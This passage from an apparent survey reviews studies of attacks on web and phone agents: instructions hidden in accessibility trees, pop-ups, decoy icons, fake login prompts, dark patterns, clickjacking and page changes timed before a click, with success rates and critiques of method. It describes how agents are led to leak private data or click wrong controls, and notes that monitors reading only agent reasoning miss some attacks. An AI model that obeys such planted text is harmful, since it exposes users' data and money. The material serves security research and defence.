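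The biggest limit on this attack is that the search needs the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to work out which changes to try. Companies keep the weights of most leading commercial models private. The strings also failed when Johnson and colleagues tried them on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, two other small open models. They note that earlier work made attacks transfer between models by optimising over several at once, but they didn't try this.

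The strings are also fragile because each one produces a command in BrowserGym's own format. Click commands contain an element's number, so a redesign of the page could send the click to a different element or to none. Johnson and colleagues suggest hiding the string in a web address, or with transparent text or CSS. Hiding it with display:none would not work, because that also keeps it out of the accessibility tree.

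An attacker doesn't always need the model's weights. *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing the security of AI agents, includes an attack that puts instructions in ordinary language in the alt text or aria-label of banner advertisements. People don't see these instructions, but an agent reading the accessibility tree does. The attacker in this scenario only has to buy advertising space.

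On a copy of the discussion site Reddit, with 114 tasks, the attack succeeded on 80.7% of tasks with GPT-4o, 60.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 48.2% with GPT-4o mini. On a copy of an online shop, with 192 tasks, the rates ranged from 25.0% to 40.6%, and Claude was the most vulnerable. The same hidden text can evidently work much better on one site than on another, which is a good reason not to treat any of these percentages as a general property of a model.

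These attacks were also much less discreet than EIA. On the Reddit copy, the agents never completed both the attacker's goal and the user's task in the same run. The banners reduced GPT-4o's success rate on user tasks from 21.2% to 11.4%. Adding a second GPT-4o to watch for attacks and stop the agent cut the attack success rate to zero, but the agent then completed no user tasks under attack either.

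### Hidden text on Android phones

On a phone, one app can't normally edit another app's interface. *MobileProbe* notes that Android's sandboxing, which keeps apps apart, makes injecting invisible HTML, as in EIA, largely infeasible for an outsider without special privileges. An app's own developer can still hide text in it, and an agent may carry the effects into other apps.

Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Not an A11y*, tested this on Samsung phones. ("A11y" is short for "accessibility".) They wrote an app that showed harmless text on the screen and included other text that appeared only in the accessibility tree. The user asked the agent to open the app and summarise it. The hidden text was an instruction to open the phone's settings, find the software's build number and report it. They chose the build number because revealing it does little harm. A trial counted as a successful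 attack only if the number appeared in the agent's responses or logs.

The experiments covered two agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, each with two open models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B. Both frameworks work mainly from the accessibility tree and use screenshots as a supplement. The hidden text succeeded in 95% of trials on MobileRun with Gemma and 65% with Qwen. On Mobile-Use, the rates were 80% with Gemma and 40% with Qwen.

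Unusually, the study also tests visible text. The table shows attack success rates per trial for hidden text and for seven channels that a person could see. Each MobileRun rate comes from 20 trials and each Mobile-Use rate from only five, so a single trial changes a Mobile-Use rate by 20 percentage points.

| Where the text was | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
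|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree only | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Overlay in the browser the agent was using | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Browser overlay during a task in another app | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| Terms and conditions on a web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Calendar entry | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Shopping list in a notes app | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
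| Notes on a contact | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |

The hidden text worked at least as well as the notification and the overlays in every column, and far better on MobileRun with Qwen. The wording probably doesn't explain this, since it was essentially the same in all four channels, but the user's task differed in each. An agent asked to summarise an app treats all the app's text as material for the task, whereas an overlay interrupts a task already under way. Text in the shopping list and on the web page, with wording adapted to each setting, worked about as well as the hidden text or better, except that the shopping-list text never succeeded on Mobile-Use with Qwen.

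This suggests that it made little difference to the agents' behavior whether a person could see the text. Hiding the text keeps the user from noticing it. A cleaner test would have used the same sentence in the same app, once visible and once hidden, but Deivasigamani and colleagues did not include one.

MobileRun can work with or without screenshots. Across the two models, attacks using hidden text succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with screenshots and the same number without. Screenshots ought to help most against hidden text, since they show the model that the instruction isn't on the screen. Across all the channels, screenshots lowered the success rate from 89% to 62% for Gemma in MobileRun's planning mode but raised it from 85% to 90% in the faster mode, which has no separate planner.

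A model that receives both the tree and the screenshot evidently does not always compare them. In SeeAct, hidden text at zero opacity could not change the goal of the task because the planning stage received only the screenshot. MobileRun gives its model both inputs together, and the hidden text can change the goal.

The success rate also leaves out attacks that partly worked. On Mobile-Use with Qwen, the agent acted on the hidden text in four of the five trials but completed the whole task in only two. If the first step had been harmful, such as deleting a file, the relevant rate might have been 80% rather than 40%. With five trials, neither number is precise. Deivasigamani and colleagues also warn that leftovers from earlier trials, such as a settings page that was already open, may have made later attacks easier.

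*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) traces several attacks on phone agents to the agents capturing the screen directly, including content that a person would never see or would ignore. In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) built attacks for both screenshots and the accessibility tree. They added a decoy control to each of 13 Android apps, intending the agent to choose it instead of the right one. For agents that read the accessibility tree, they placed controls about 1.3 millimetres across in a transparent layer and changed the descriptions of real controls to make them seem locked.

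For agents that read screenshots, they put the decoy behind the phone's front camera, where the hardware covers part of the display but the screenshot still contains the whole image. They also wrote misleading text in a colour that differed from the background by only 12 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. In an online questionnaire with screenshots, none of the participants noticed this text before the researchers told them where to look. (The paper gives the number of participants as 186 in one place and 195 in another.)

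Li and colleagues fixed the content of each app before the test, without knowing what users would ask for. Across 546 tasks, with five agent frameworks and three models, the agents chose the decoy in 67.2% of cases in the running apps and 77.4% in static tests of the first action. These averages combine attacks through the accessibility tree with attacks through screenshots, so they don't give a separate rate for either. They still suggest that an agent can't avoid hidden elements by ignoring the tree. Such an agent misses the tiny controls, but the faint text and the decoy behind the camera are designed to reach agents that read screenshots.

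The attacker here is the app's developer, who could already misuse anything the user enters in the app. An agent could also give the developer a route to the rest of the phone. The build-number experiment, in which text in one app sent the agent into the settings, is the one that demonstrates such a route.

### Newer models and products

Nobody appears to have repeated the 177 steps of EIA with a leading model from 2026. Later work mostly compares its own attacks with EIA, as *MIRAGE* does, or uses EIA samples as test material, as does *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for software that detects planted instructions. Neither approach shows how often a current agent would type a name into an invisible field. The Android studies use recent models, but Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B are much smaller than the models behind the main commercial agents.

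Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025) reports the closest thing to a replication on a commercial product. The company tested its own browser extension against malicious form fields that were in the DOM but invisible to people. These fields were one of four browser-specific attack types in the test set, which also included text in web addresses and tab titles. New safeguards reduced the attack success rate on this set from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic ran the tests in a mode where Claude acts without asking the user to approve each step.

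That is encouraging, but the company did not publish the size of the set or a separate rate for the form fields. Zero successes in 2,000 attempts would be much stronger evidence than zero in 20. On a broader set of 123 test cases, which were not mainly about hidden elements, the same safeguards reduced the rate only from 23.6% to 11.2%. Anthropic later reported a rate of 1% for its browser agent, again for planted instructions in general, and said that this was still a meaningful risk.

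Unlike attacks that use a hidden field, a more recent attack on commercial products can rely on an element that doesn't exist. Many agents read a numbered list of the controls on a page. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that text on the page can imitate an entry in this list and attach a misleading description to the number of a real control. The agent then picks that number and clicks the wrong thing. This worked on Claude in Chrome, on Google's Antigravity and on Nanobrowser, an open-source browser agent. All three numbered the controls in sequence, so an attacker could predict the numbers. Claude in Chrome did ask the user to confirm the click, but it didn't tell them which element it was about to click or why.

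The attack failed on OpenAI's Atlas browser, which gave each control a random identifier that an attacker couldn't guess. Random identifiers are an easy fix for imitation entries, but they wouldn't stop the invisible name field in EIA, because that field is really on the page and the browser agent would give it a valid identifier.

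## Experiments with visible decoys and distracting controls

Decoy controls, unlike hidden form fields, are visible. Most experiments with them had no human participants, although the researchers often assume that a person would know not to click them.

### Pop-ups that repeat the user's request

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, describes an early experiment of this kind. The researchers placed pop-ups on the screens of agents doing 50 easy desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and 72 easy website tasks from the VisualWebArena benchmark. The agents ran on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On OSWorld, the researchers tested each model once with plain screenshots and once with set-of-marks and an accessibility tree, while on VisualWebArena they tested only set-of-marks.

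Each pop-up had up to four parts. An attention hook summed up the user's request in a few words to make the pop-up seem relevant to the task. An instruction told the agent to click at the pop-up's own coordinates or, on VisualWebArena, on its numbered label. A banner reading "OK" made the pop-up look like a button. For agents that received an accessibility tree, a hidden description repeated the hook and the instruction as text.

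Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents clicked a pop-up, as a share of the steps at which one was on the screen. This attack success rate averaged 93% for screenshot agents on OSWorld, 92% for set-of-marks agents on OSWorld and 73% on VisualWebArena, or 86% overall. Individual results ranged from 62.1%, for GPT-4o on VisualWebArena, to 100%, for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from screenshots.

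When an agent clicked a pop-up, the test software ignored the click and the agent lost a step. On OSWorld, where the limit was 15 steps, these lost steps kept every agent from completing more than 10% of the tasks, although some had completed over half without the pop-ups. On VisualWebArena, the agents still completed 43% to 49% of the tasks, compared with 49% to 64% without the pop-ups. More than half of those tasks need five steps or fewer and the limit was 30, so an agent could waste many clicks and still finish.

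Because the button did nothing, the 86% average reflects both how easily the pop-up fooled the agents and how thoroughly they got stuck afterwards. After a click, the agent faced much the same screen, with the pop-up still on it. The researchers had set the models to give as little random variation as possible, so a model that had just clicked the pop-up was likely to click it again. On a real site, the first click would have opened another page or started a download, and the agent might not have clicked a second time.

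In one test of a defence, the agent clicked a pop-up in only 5.9% of steps but at least once in 32% of tasks, so the per-step rate made the danger look small.

### What each part of the pop-up did

Companies have since replaced all five models, so the headline rates are out of date. The study's more lasting results come from tests in which Zhang and colleagues changed one part of the pop-up at a time, using GPT-4 Turbo on OSWorld and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. The table gives the attack success rate per step.

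| Pop-up | OSWorld, screenshots | OSWorld, set-of-marks | VisualWebArena, set-of-marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Hook guesses the request from the screen | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
| Hook is a false virus alert | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| Instruction says only "click here" | 11.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| Banner says "advertisement" instead of "OK" | 66.5% | 77.9% | 56.7% |
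| Hidden description is empty | Not applicable | 68.1% | 42.9% |
| Half the size | 87.4% | 90.1% | 60.0% |
| No text at all | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

The agents almost never clicked a blank pop-up, so the pop-ups' effect came almost entirely from their words. Size hardly mattered as long as the words were readable.

The change to the hook matters most for judging real risk. By default, the attacker knew what the user had asked the agent to do, which someone who buys advertising space normally wouldn't know. When a language model had to guess the request from what was on the screen, the average attack success rate fell to about 32%, and on VisualWebArena it fell to 8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a real attacker could guess better, for example by using the visitor's browsing history. Guessing is also easy on some pages, such as a checkout page, where a pop-up could mention placing the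 order and be right nearly every time.

The false virus alert doesn't require the attacker to guess the user's request, and it worked almost as well as the real request on the agent that used screenshots. It did much worse on agents that also received the alert as text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training, which deals mostly with text, made the models less likely to act on the alert in that form. However, the two set-of-marks results, 58.3% and 1.1%, come from different models on different benchmarks, so something else must also have affected them.

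The success of "click here" depended on how the agent located the pop-up. A set-of-marks agent could read the number on the pop-up and return it, and the attack worked in 72.8% of steps on OSWorld. A screenshot agent had to work out the pop-up's position itself, and the rate was 11.3%. Telling the agent to click at random coordinates worked about as well (11.8%). The usual pop-up supplied its exact coordinates, which spared the agent the hardest part, finding where to click. Without any attack, GPT-4 Turbo completed only 18% of these tasks from screenshots, compared with 52% using set-of-marks. Its difficulty in locating elements from screenshots protected it from a vague instruction, and a model that can find buttons reliably would presumably lose that protection.

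Removing the hidden description, which only the agent could read, lowered the rate from 91.8% to 68.1% on OSWorld and from 62.1% to 42.9% on VisualWebArena. An agent's software could drop such descriptions from advertisements, but going by these figures, the visible pop-up alone would still work more than half the time on OSWorld.

Zhang and colleagues also read what the agents wrote before acting in 50 successful attacks on each type of agent on OSWorld. About nine in ten of these notes mentioned the coordinates or the number in the instruction. The screenshot agents mentioned the "OK" in 52% of cases and the summary of the request in 2%. Set-of-marks agents mentioned the "OK" in 6% of cases and the summary, which they had also received as text, in 62%.

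In some attacks, agents didn't mention the pop-up in their notes. One agent correctly planned to click the "From" field on an airline's website, then sent its click to the pop-up's coordinates. SeeAct made the same kind of error with the invisible form fields. A monitor that checked only the agent's written reasoning would have missed the click on the pop-up.

The pop-ups tended to fail when the agent had something more obvious to do. If the user wanted a fact that was already on the page, the agent usually just gave the answer. If the request mentioned the terminal and a terminal window was open, it typed a command.

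### Decoys that give no orders

All these pop-ups contained an instruction, so they were prompt injections as well as decoys. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a plain icon in the wrong place could also mislead a model. The researchers used 885 screenshots of phones, desktops and websites, each with a one-step instruction for the model and a known correct control. They pasted in harmless icons from real interfaces and checked whether the model still clicked in the right place.

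A vision model acted as the editor. It received the screenshot, the instruction and the outline of the correct control, then described an icon and proposed a position for it. Software fetched the closest match from a large library and pasted it in, provided that it met two conditions:

IoU(b̂, b\*) < τ₁ and cos(φ(e), φ(e\*)) < τ₂

Here b̂ is the outline of the new icon and b\* that of the correct control. IoU is the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, so the limit τ₁ stops the icon from covering the control. The function φ turns each image into a list of numbers. The cosine measures the similarity between the lists for the new icon e and the correct control e\*, so the limit τ₂ rules out near-copies.

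The search ran for up to five rounds, each with three proposals of up to three icons. If no proposal made the model miss, the software kept the one that had moved the click furthest from the correct control and added more icons to it in the next round. The attack counted as successful on a screenshot if any attempt within the five rounds worked, so the resulting rates are much higher than the chance that a single icon misleads the agent.

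Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model from February 2026, was the hardest to mislead of the nine models in the main comparison. It missed the correct control on 7.0% of screenshots within one round and on 22.2% within five. The researchers developed the icons against UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, which missed on 33.0%, while GUI-Owl-7B, another open model, missed on 51.7%. Icons developed against GUI-Owl instead gave nearly the same rates on every model, so an attacker apparently doesn't need access to the victim's model.

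An agent can miss the right control without clicking the decoy. Claude clicked an injected icon on 15.3% of screenshots, UI-TARS on 23.7% and GUI-Owl on 23.3%. In more than half of GUI-Owl's failures, the click landed on something other than an injected icon. Such misses would suit an attacker who only wants the task to fail, but not one who wants the agent to open a particular page.

As a comparison, Yang and colleagues scattered icons at random. This made Claude miss on only about 3% of screenshots, and the models rarely clicked the random icons. They then continued the attack on screenshots where it had already succeeded once. UI-TARS clicked an injected icon in 22.7% of these later attempts when the icons were planned and 0.75% when they were random. The researchers conclude that the planned icons caused the errors, while the random ones only coincided with them.

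That conclusion is a little too strong, because UI-TARS missed the correct control in about 58% of the later attempts with either kind of icon. Some screenshots were apparently easy to get wrong after any change, and good placement mainly determined where the wrong click went. But planned icons caused a first failure on far more screenshots (33% compared with about 8%).

The attack needs no knowledge of the model, but whoever edited the image knew the exact instruction and the position of the correct control, which is even more than the pop-up attacker knew. The icons were only pixels in a still image, so the experiment tests a single click and doesn't show what a whole agent would do after missing the correct control.

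In *Magnetic Ads*, a student project at the University of Washington, Navot assumed a weaker attacker who controls only an advertisement on an otherwise trustworthy site and has to guess which button the agent is looking for. The advertisements imitated page controls. Navot asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Molmo where to click to get a deal, and needed fewer than five queries per model to produce an advertisement that fooled the model three times out of three. This shows that the trick can work with few queries, but not how often an ordinary advertisement would succeed, because each advertisement was chosen for having worked and was tried only three times.

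Navot also made advertisements that looked normal to people but contained small changes to their pixels. The method repeats one update:

p ← clip(p − ε · sign(∂L/∂p), p₀ − δ, p₀ + δ)

Here p is a pixel's current value and p₀ is its original value. The loss L measures how far the model's output is from the false answer that the wanted button is inside the advertisement. Each step moves the pixel's value by ε in the direction that reduces this loss, and clipping keeps it within δ of p₀. With δ at 5% of the full range, about 13 of 256 levels, the changes were very hard to see on a textured image.

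The only model in this test was a small object detector that Navot had trained on about 60 screenshots from three shopping sites. It labeled parts of the advertisement as search bars and purchase buttons. The method requires the model's weights, and the effect disappeared when the image was shown at another resolution. Navot expects the method to work on larger models too, but lacked the computing power to test this.

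### A false step that fits any task

Zhang and colleagues' pop-ups became much less effective when the attacker had to guess the user's request. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that avoids this problem by demanding a login, which could plausibly come before almost anything a person does on a website.

Researchers copied 80 web pages and added a pop-up to each. The pop-up had a false login button, a working close button and a statement that made logging in seem necessary. The false button led to a page that requested private information. The attacker did not know the user's task, the model or the design of the agent.

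GPT-4o wrote the statement for each page. It first summarised the page and made up an ordinary task a visitor might have. Two test models then read each draft alongside this task, one with a reminder to avoid suspicious instructions. If both chose the login button, the draft was ready. Otherwise, the software combined, shortened or reworded the drafts and tried again.

Guo and colleagues tested the finished pages on 1,175 tasks, with at most five steps per task. The agents ran on Browser Use, an open-source framework, with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, they clicked the false login button in 93% of tasks and entered private information in 86%. These rates are per task, so they can't be compared directly with the pop-up study's per-step rates.

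The gap between the two percentages was small for Gemini and Claude, which nearly always filled in the form once they reached it. GPT-4o and DeepSeek more often left it incomplete or went back to the original task. Guo and colleagues argue that a model's tendency to finish what it starts makes this attack worse. Three differently designed agents running GPT-4o leaked information in 68% to 89% of tasks. One of them, Skyvern, has a separate component that validates progress, but such a component may well treat a completed login as progress.

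The researchers also ran three tasks three times each on every page. With Browser Use, each of the 80 pages obtained private information in at least one of its nine attempts, whichever model the agent used.

These numbers apply to an agent that has already reached a copied site and has had the user's private details in its instructions from the start. Without those details, it would have had nothing to type. The attack's inventors also describe it as a prompt injection, since the statement steers the agent in words. Its request differs from that of a cruder injection because login prompts are common on web pages. Many sites do require a login, so an agent told to ignore all such prompts would be useless there.

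### Distraction without an attacker

Nearly every shopping site has coupons, newsletter boxes and sponsored products that compete for attention but were not designed to fool an agent. In *Caution for the Environment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often such things led an agent away from its task. They made 1,198 simulated screens, each with a pop-up box, a false search result, an invented product among the recommendations, or a chat in which other people discussed how to do something else. Each model saw a screen and a goal and chose one action, which the researchers marked as correct, distracted or invalid.

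GPT-4o followed the distraction in 9.1% of cases on average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14.3% and GLM-4V, a Chinese commercial model, in 28.4%. SeeClick, a small model trained for interfaces, had the lowest rate at 6.8%, but 47% of its actions were invalid, so it often failed even when it didn't follow the distraction.

GPT-4o's rate ranged from 2.4% on the search pages to 19.1% in the chats. It is a bit generous to call the chats harmless, because they contained explicit directions for another task, which are close to a planted instruction even if nobody aimed them at the agent. The pop-up boxes, where GPT-4o's rate was 6.5%, are probably a better guide to ordinary accidents.

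Ma and colleagues expected some errors to come from difficulty reading the screen, so they also gave the models a written list of the available actions. On the pop-up screens, the list raised GPT-4o's distraction rate from 6.5% to 26.0% and lowered its share of correct actions from 86.6% to 73.0%. The older GPT-4V also became more distracted, from 6.6% to 16.3%, but its share of correct actions rose from 67% to 83% because it almost stopped giving invalid answers. A list helps a model that can't find the controls, but it also presents the coupon's button in the same way as the button that closes the coupon. The accessibility tree and the text list in set-of-marks have the same drawback.

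In a small follow-up with eight goals, the researchers kept the same kind of pop-up and page but reworded one button to manipulate the agent. Rewording the button that accepted the pop-up's offer so that it also seemed to fit the user's request raised GPT-4o's distraction rate from 5.0% to 39.5%, although the rest of the box still made clear what the button did. Rewording only the refusal button, in emotional language, raised the rate to 33.3%.

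The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-4 wrote most of the distractions. The study also used simulated screens, so it can't measure how often an agent encounters such distractions in ordinary use. At GPT-4o's rate of 6.5%, an agent would take about one distracted action every 300 pages if one page in 20 had a box like these, or about one every 15 pages if every page did.

### How size, colour and position shift the choice

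At the shopper's checkout, the button for the paid subscription was larger than the real one. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such visual differences affect agents' choices. They saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR and changed the look of the first item on each, such as a laptop or a hotel, but not its text or function. The agent scrolled through the page and clicked the item it preferred. The researchers tested 48 changes, with 50 trials for each, on OpenAI's computer-use model and three small open models: UI-TARS 7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-4.1V-9B.

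Agents chose the item in more trials when it had a coloured background, with an average increase of 11.7 percentage points. An orange background raised the rate for OpenAI's model from 36.4% to 49.6%. A green one raised GLM's rate from 28% to 77%, but one shade of purple lowered it to 6%. Enlarging the item by half raised Qwen's rate from 32% to 68%.

Moving an item further down the page made the agents choose it less often. On the Booking page, UI-TARS chose the first hotel in 18% of trials but never chose it after the researchers moved it to the middle. Moving an item into a sidebar reduced selection even more. OpenAI's model chose the sidebar item in 5.5% of trials but mentioned it in its reasoning in 45%, so it had often noticed the item and passed over it. UI-TARS mentioned the item in only 15.5% of trials, so it seems mostly to have overlooked it.

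Font styles and text colours had little consistent effect. Blurring an item's photograph also made little difference, except with Qwen, but blurring the whole item, including its text, made the agents less likely to choose it. The models evidently judged items by their text, while colour, size and position affected which items they considered.

These choices had no right answer. A user who asks for a laptop leaves room for preference, unlike one who asks the agent to press "Place order". The effects may well be smaller when the wording points to one control, but the study doesn't test that. They could be strongest when two labels are both plausible, such as "Continue" and "Complete my order", which is also where a designer would want to use decoys.

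The results also cast some doubt on advertisements as a way to reach agents. OpenAI's model chose the item in 20.5% of trials when it was in a banner, just over half its usual rate. Navot's imitation buttons worked when the agent was deciding where to click for a deal, but an agent comparing laptops may never consider them.

### Would a person have ignored them?

Zhang and colleagues write that people would typically recognise and ignore their pop-ups, and Navot considers the imitation advertisements unlikely to fool a human, but neither tested this. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research on web design to compare their agents with people, and Guo and colleagues report no human results alongside their main ones. Li and colleagues showed people screenshots of their faint text on Android, but measured whether people would notice it, not whether they would act on it.

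The claim about pop-ups is partly plausible. Few people would obey a box that told them to click at particular coordinates, but many might press "OK" to get rid of it. The agents probably differed more from people in how they repeated clicks, since a person who had pressed a button three times with no effect would most likely try something else. The experiment can't confirm even this without people doing the same tasks.

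Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, gave people and agents the same pages. They chose 39 tasks on 19 websites, including airlines, health services and government offices, and made six deceptive versions of each task, 234 pages in all. The agents were Operator, an early web agent from OpenAI, and five language models running on Browser Use: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers instructed the agents to protect the user's privacy and gave them a fictional person's details, such as a credit score and a health insurance number. Each of 39 people recruited online then did six of the tasks with the same details.

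The table shows the share of pages on which each deception worked. A range gives the lowest and highest rates among the five models on Browser Use.

| What the page did | Five models on Browser Use | Operator | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for private data that the task didn't need | 18–77% | 8% | 74% |
| Added a link to a phishing page that asked for private data | 3–38% | 0% | 38% |
| Switched on a paid membership by default | 87–100% | 74% | 77% or 36% |
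| Urged the visitor to switch on a paid membership | 0–3% | 0% | 69% or 67% |
| Put a harmful command in the fine print of a privacy policy | 41–74% | 18% | 90% |
| Added a link that froze the page | 0–18% | 0% | 10% |

People gave unnecessary private data about as often as Claude, the worst of the agents on that test (29 people out of 39, compared with 30 pages for Claude). They fell for the phishing link as often as Claude and GPT-4o did. More than two thirds of people switched on the membership when the page urged them to, but the agents hardly ever did. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the agents' narrow attention to the task, which leads them to leave the membership switch alone when they have no reason to touch it, whatever the page says.

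The fine-print rates are harder to compare because the researchers defined a successful attack differently for each group. An attack on an agent succeeded if the agent carried out the command in the policy, for example by opening a phishing page and entering private data there. An attack on a person succeeded if the person just accepted the policy and then entered data that the task didn't need. Of the 39 people, 38 accepted the policy, probably without reading it. But 74% also gave up unnecessary data on pages that had no fine print, so the policy may have contributed little to the 90% rate.

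Operator's low rates call for similar caution because it completed only 26% to 51% of the tasks, depending on the deception, and an agent that gives up early has fewer chances to leak anything. On the pages with the default membership, its rate was 74% but it completed only 41% of the tasks, so many of the counted cases must come from forms it never submitted successfully.

The participants were also paid three dollars to type an invented person's credit score, so they had less at stake than they would at home and may have been careless. But the researchers had told them to avoid privacy violations, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each person saw each deception once, so one participant accounts for 2.6 percentage points in the result for each deception.

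Of the six deceptions, only the membership that was on by default might clearly support the idea that agents fall for things people would catch. All five models on Browser Use left it on in at least 87% of cases. Chen and colleagues say in their discussion that only 36% of people did so, and conclude that people are more cautious about such settings. But their results table gives 77%, which would mean people left it on slightly more often than Operator did. The preprint doesn't explain the difference.

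## Experiments with clicks that land on the wrong element

An agent whose click is redirected has chosen the right control, unlike an agent that falls for a decoy. Attackers redirected people's clicks long before computer-use agents existed, and the defences developed then partly explain the results when researchers tried the same attack on agents.

### Clickjacking and tapjacking

Clickjacking makes a person click a control on one website when they think they are clicking something else. In the best-known version, the attacker's page loads Facebook's "Like" button, makes it transparent and lays it over a button that offers a free iPad. A visitor who tries to claim the iPad clicks "Like" on the attacker's site instead, and the visitor's friends see a post about it. The trick works because a transparent element still receives clicks.

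Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues describe several other versions in *Clickjacking* (2012). An attacker can cover only the amount and the recipient on a payment form and leave the "Pay" button showing. A page can also hide the real mouse pointer and draw a false one some distance away, or wait until the person is about to click and then move the target under the pointer. People need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change on the screen, so they can't stop the click in time.

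In tests on people recruited online, an attack that revealed who was visiting a site succeeded 98% of the time. An attack that stole private data succeeded 47% of the time, and one that switched on the webcam succeeded 43% of the time. The webcam attack displayed a false pointer, which would presumably not fool an agent that sends its click straight to a coordinate. Swapping the element just before the click should work much better on an agent than on a person, because the agent may not look at the screen again for several seconds.

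The main browser defence lets a website forbid other sites to embed its pages, using a setting called X-Frame-Options or a newer one called frame-ancestors. If a bank uses either one, another site can't load the bank's pages as a transparent layer over its own. Facebook could not use these settings for the Like button, which exists to be embedded. Huang and colleagues got around the protection on some approval pages by opening them in pop-up windows. *On the Fragility and Limitations of Current Browser-Provided Clickjacking Protection Schemes* (2012) reports that about 15% of the sites it analysed protected themselves against clickjacking, though that figure is far too old to describe the web today.

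Browser makers also began making some security dialogs ignore clicks for a moment after they appear, which gives a person time to notice the dialog. This protects an agent much less, because its click may arrive several seconds later, when the dialog accepts clicks but the agent still hasn't seen it.

These defences mostly protect one site from another. They don't stop a page from rearranging its own buttons.

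In tapjacking, the phone version of this attack, a visible layer ignores taps, so they pass through to a control behind it that the user can't see (Lim, 2015, *Android Tapjacking Vulnerability*). Android makes apps request permission for sensitive actions, but a tapjacker can try to get the user to press "Allow" without knowing it. Some protections check for suspicious overlays. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of phone agents, notes that researchers were still finding variants in 2025 that needed no permissions.

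### A hidden payment behind a blog button

In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025), Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tried clickjacking on OpenAI's Operator. They built a page whose "Enter the blog" button lined up with a hidden form from another site. Clicking the button submitted the form, which triggered a simulated payment.

The researchers asked Operator to enter the blog and summarise the latest post. Operator pressed the only visible button, and the click submitted the payment form in the user's logged-in session. Operator did not ask the user to confirm the payment. A rule that an agent must ask before paying doesn't help when the agent thinks it is opening a blog. The site's records would have shown an ordinary click by the user.

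This case study gives no success rate, so it shows that the attack could work but not how often. Jones and colleagues also report similar behaviour in other, unnamed agents. They disclosed the problem to OpenAI, and the Operator team has since added mitigations.

Jones and colleagues attribute the result partly to timing, because an agent plans from a snapshot of a page that may have changed by the time it clicks. But the page didn't need to change, since the hidden form could have been in place from the start, and a person would probably have pressed the same button. On that reading, this was ordinary clickjacking with an agent as the victim, and the payment site would have prevented it by refusing to be embedded. A person, though, might have become suspicious when the blog didn't open.

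### When the page changes before the click

Other attacks do depend on timing. They exploit a kind of weakness called "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU). In the classic example, a program checks that it may open a file with a certain name, an attacker puts a different file under that name, and the program opens the new file without checking again. Operating systems reduce the problem by letting programs keep a reference to the file they checked instead of looking up its name again. They can also combine the check and the use in one operation.

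A web page offers an agent no such combined operation. The agent can't freeze the page while it thinks, and to the browser, it is just another source of clicks. Jiang and colleagues define the resulting weakness like this:

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Here s_c is the state of the page when the agent looks at it, and s_u is the state when the action arrives. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The condition holds if the page has changed and the same action now refers to something different. (The second half implies the first, since an action can't have two targets in the same state.)

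Suppose the agent at the shopper's checkout takes a screenshot in which "Place order" covers the area from x = 600 to 760 and y = 480 to 520. It decides to click at (680, 500). Three seconds later, the page opens a subscription offer, and the offer's "Start trial" button covers the same area. The click arrives four seconds after that:

Bind(click at (680, 500), s_c) = "Place order"

Bind(click at (680, 500), s_u) = "Start trial"

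The agent correctly read the page it saw, but it started a trial. If the offer had opened in a corner of the window, the page would still have changed, but the click would have reached "Place order" and the condition would not have been met.

An element-level action may avoid the problem, because a request to click element 12 has the same target in both states if element 12 is still "Place order". But some programs carry out the request by locating the element's centre and sending an ordinary click to that position, which the overlay can still receive. Element references can also go wrong without any change in timing, as with the imitation list entries in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*.

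Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, studied timing failures that occur without an attacker. They gave agents simple tasks on screens that kept changing, such as clicking a balloon that drifted across the window. In one example, the agent chose the right position in its screenshot but missed the balloon by 84 pixels.

Chen and Wang also compared two versions of their tasks. In both, an agent received the same changing images at the same times, but in one version its chance to respond could run out while it was thinking. A planning agent succeeded in 96% of trials when the chance stayed open and in 29% when it could run out. Most benchmarks wait for the agent to respond, so they would not reveal this weakness.

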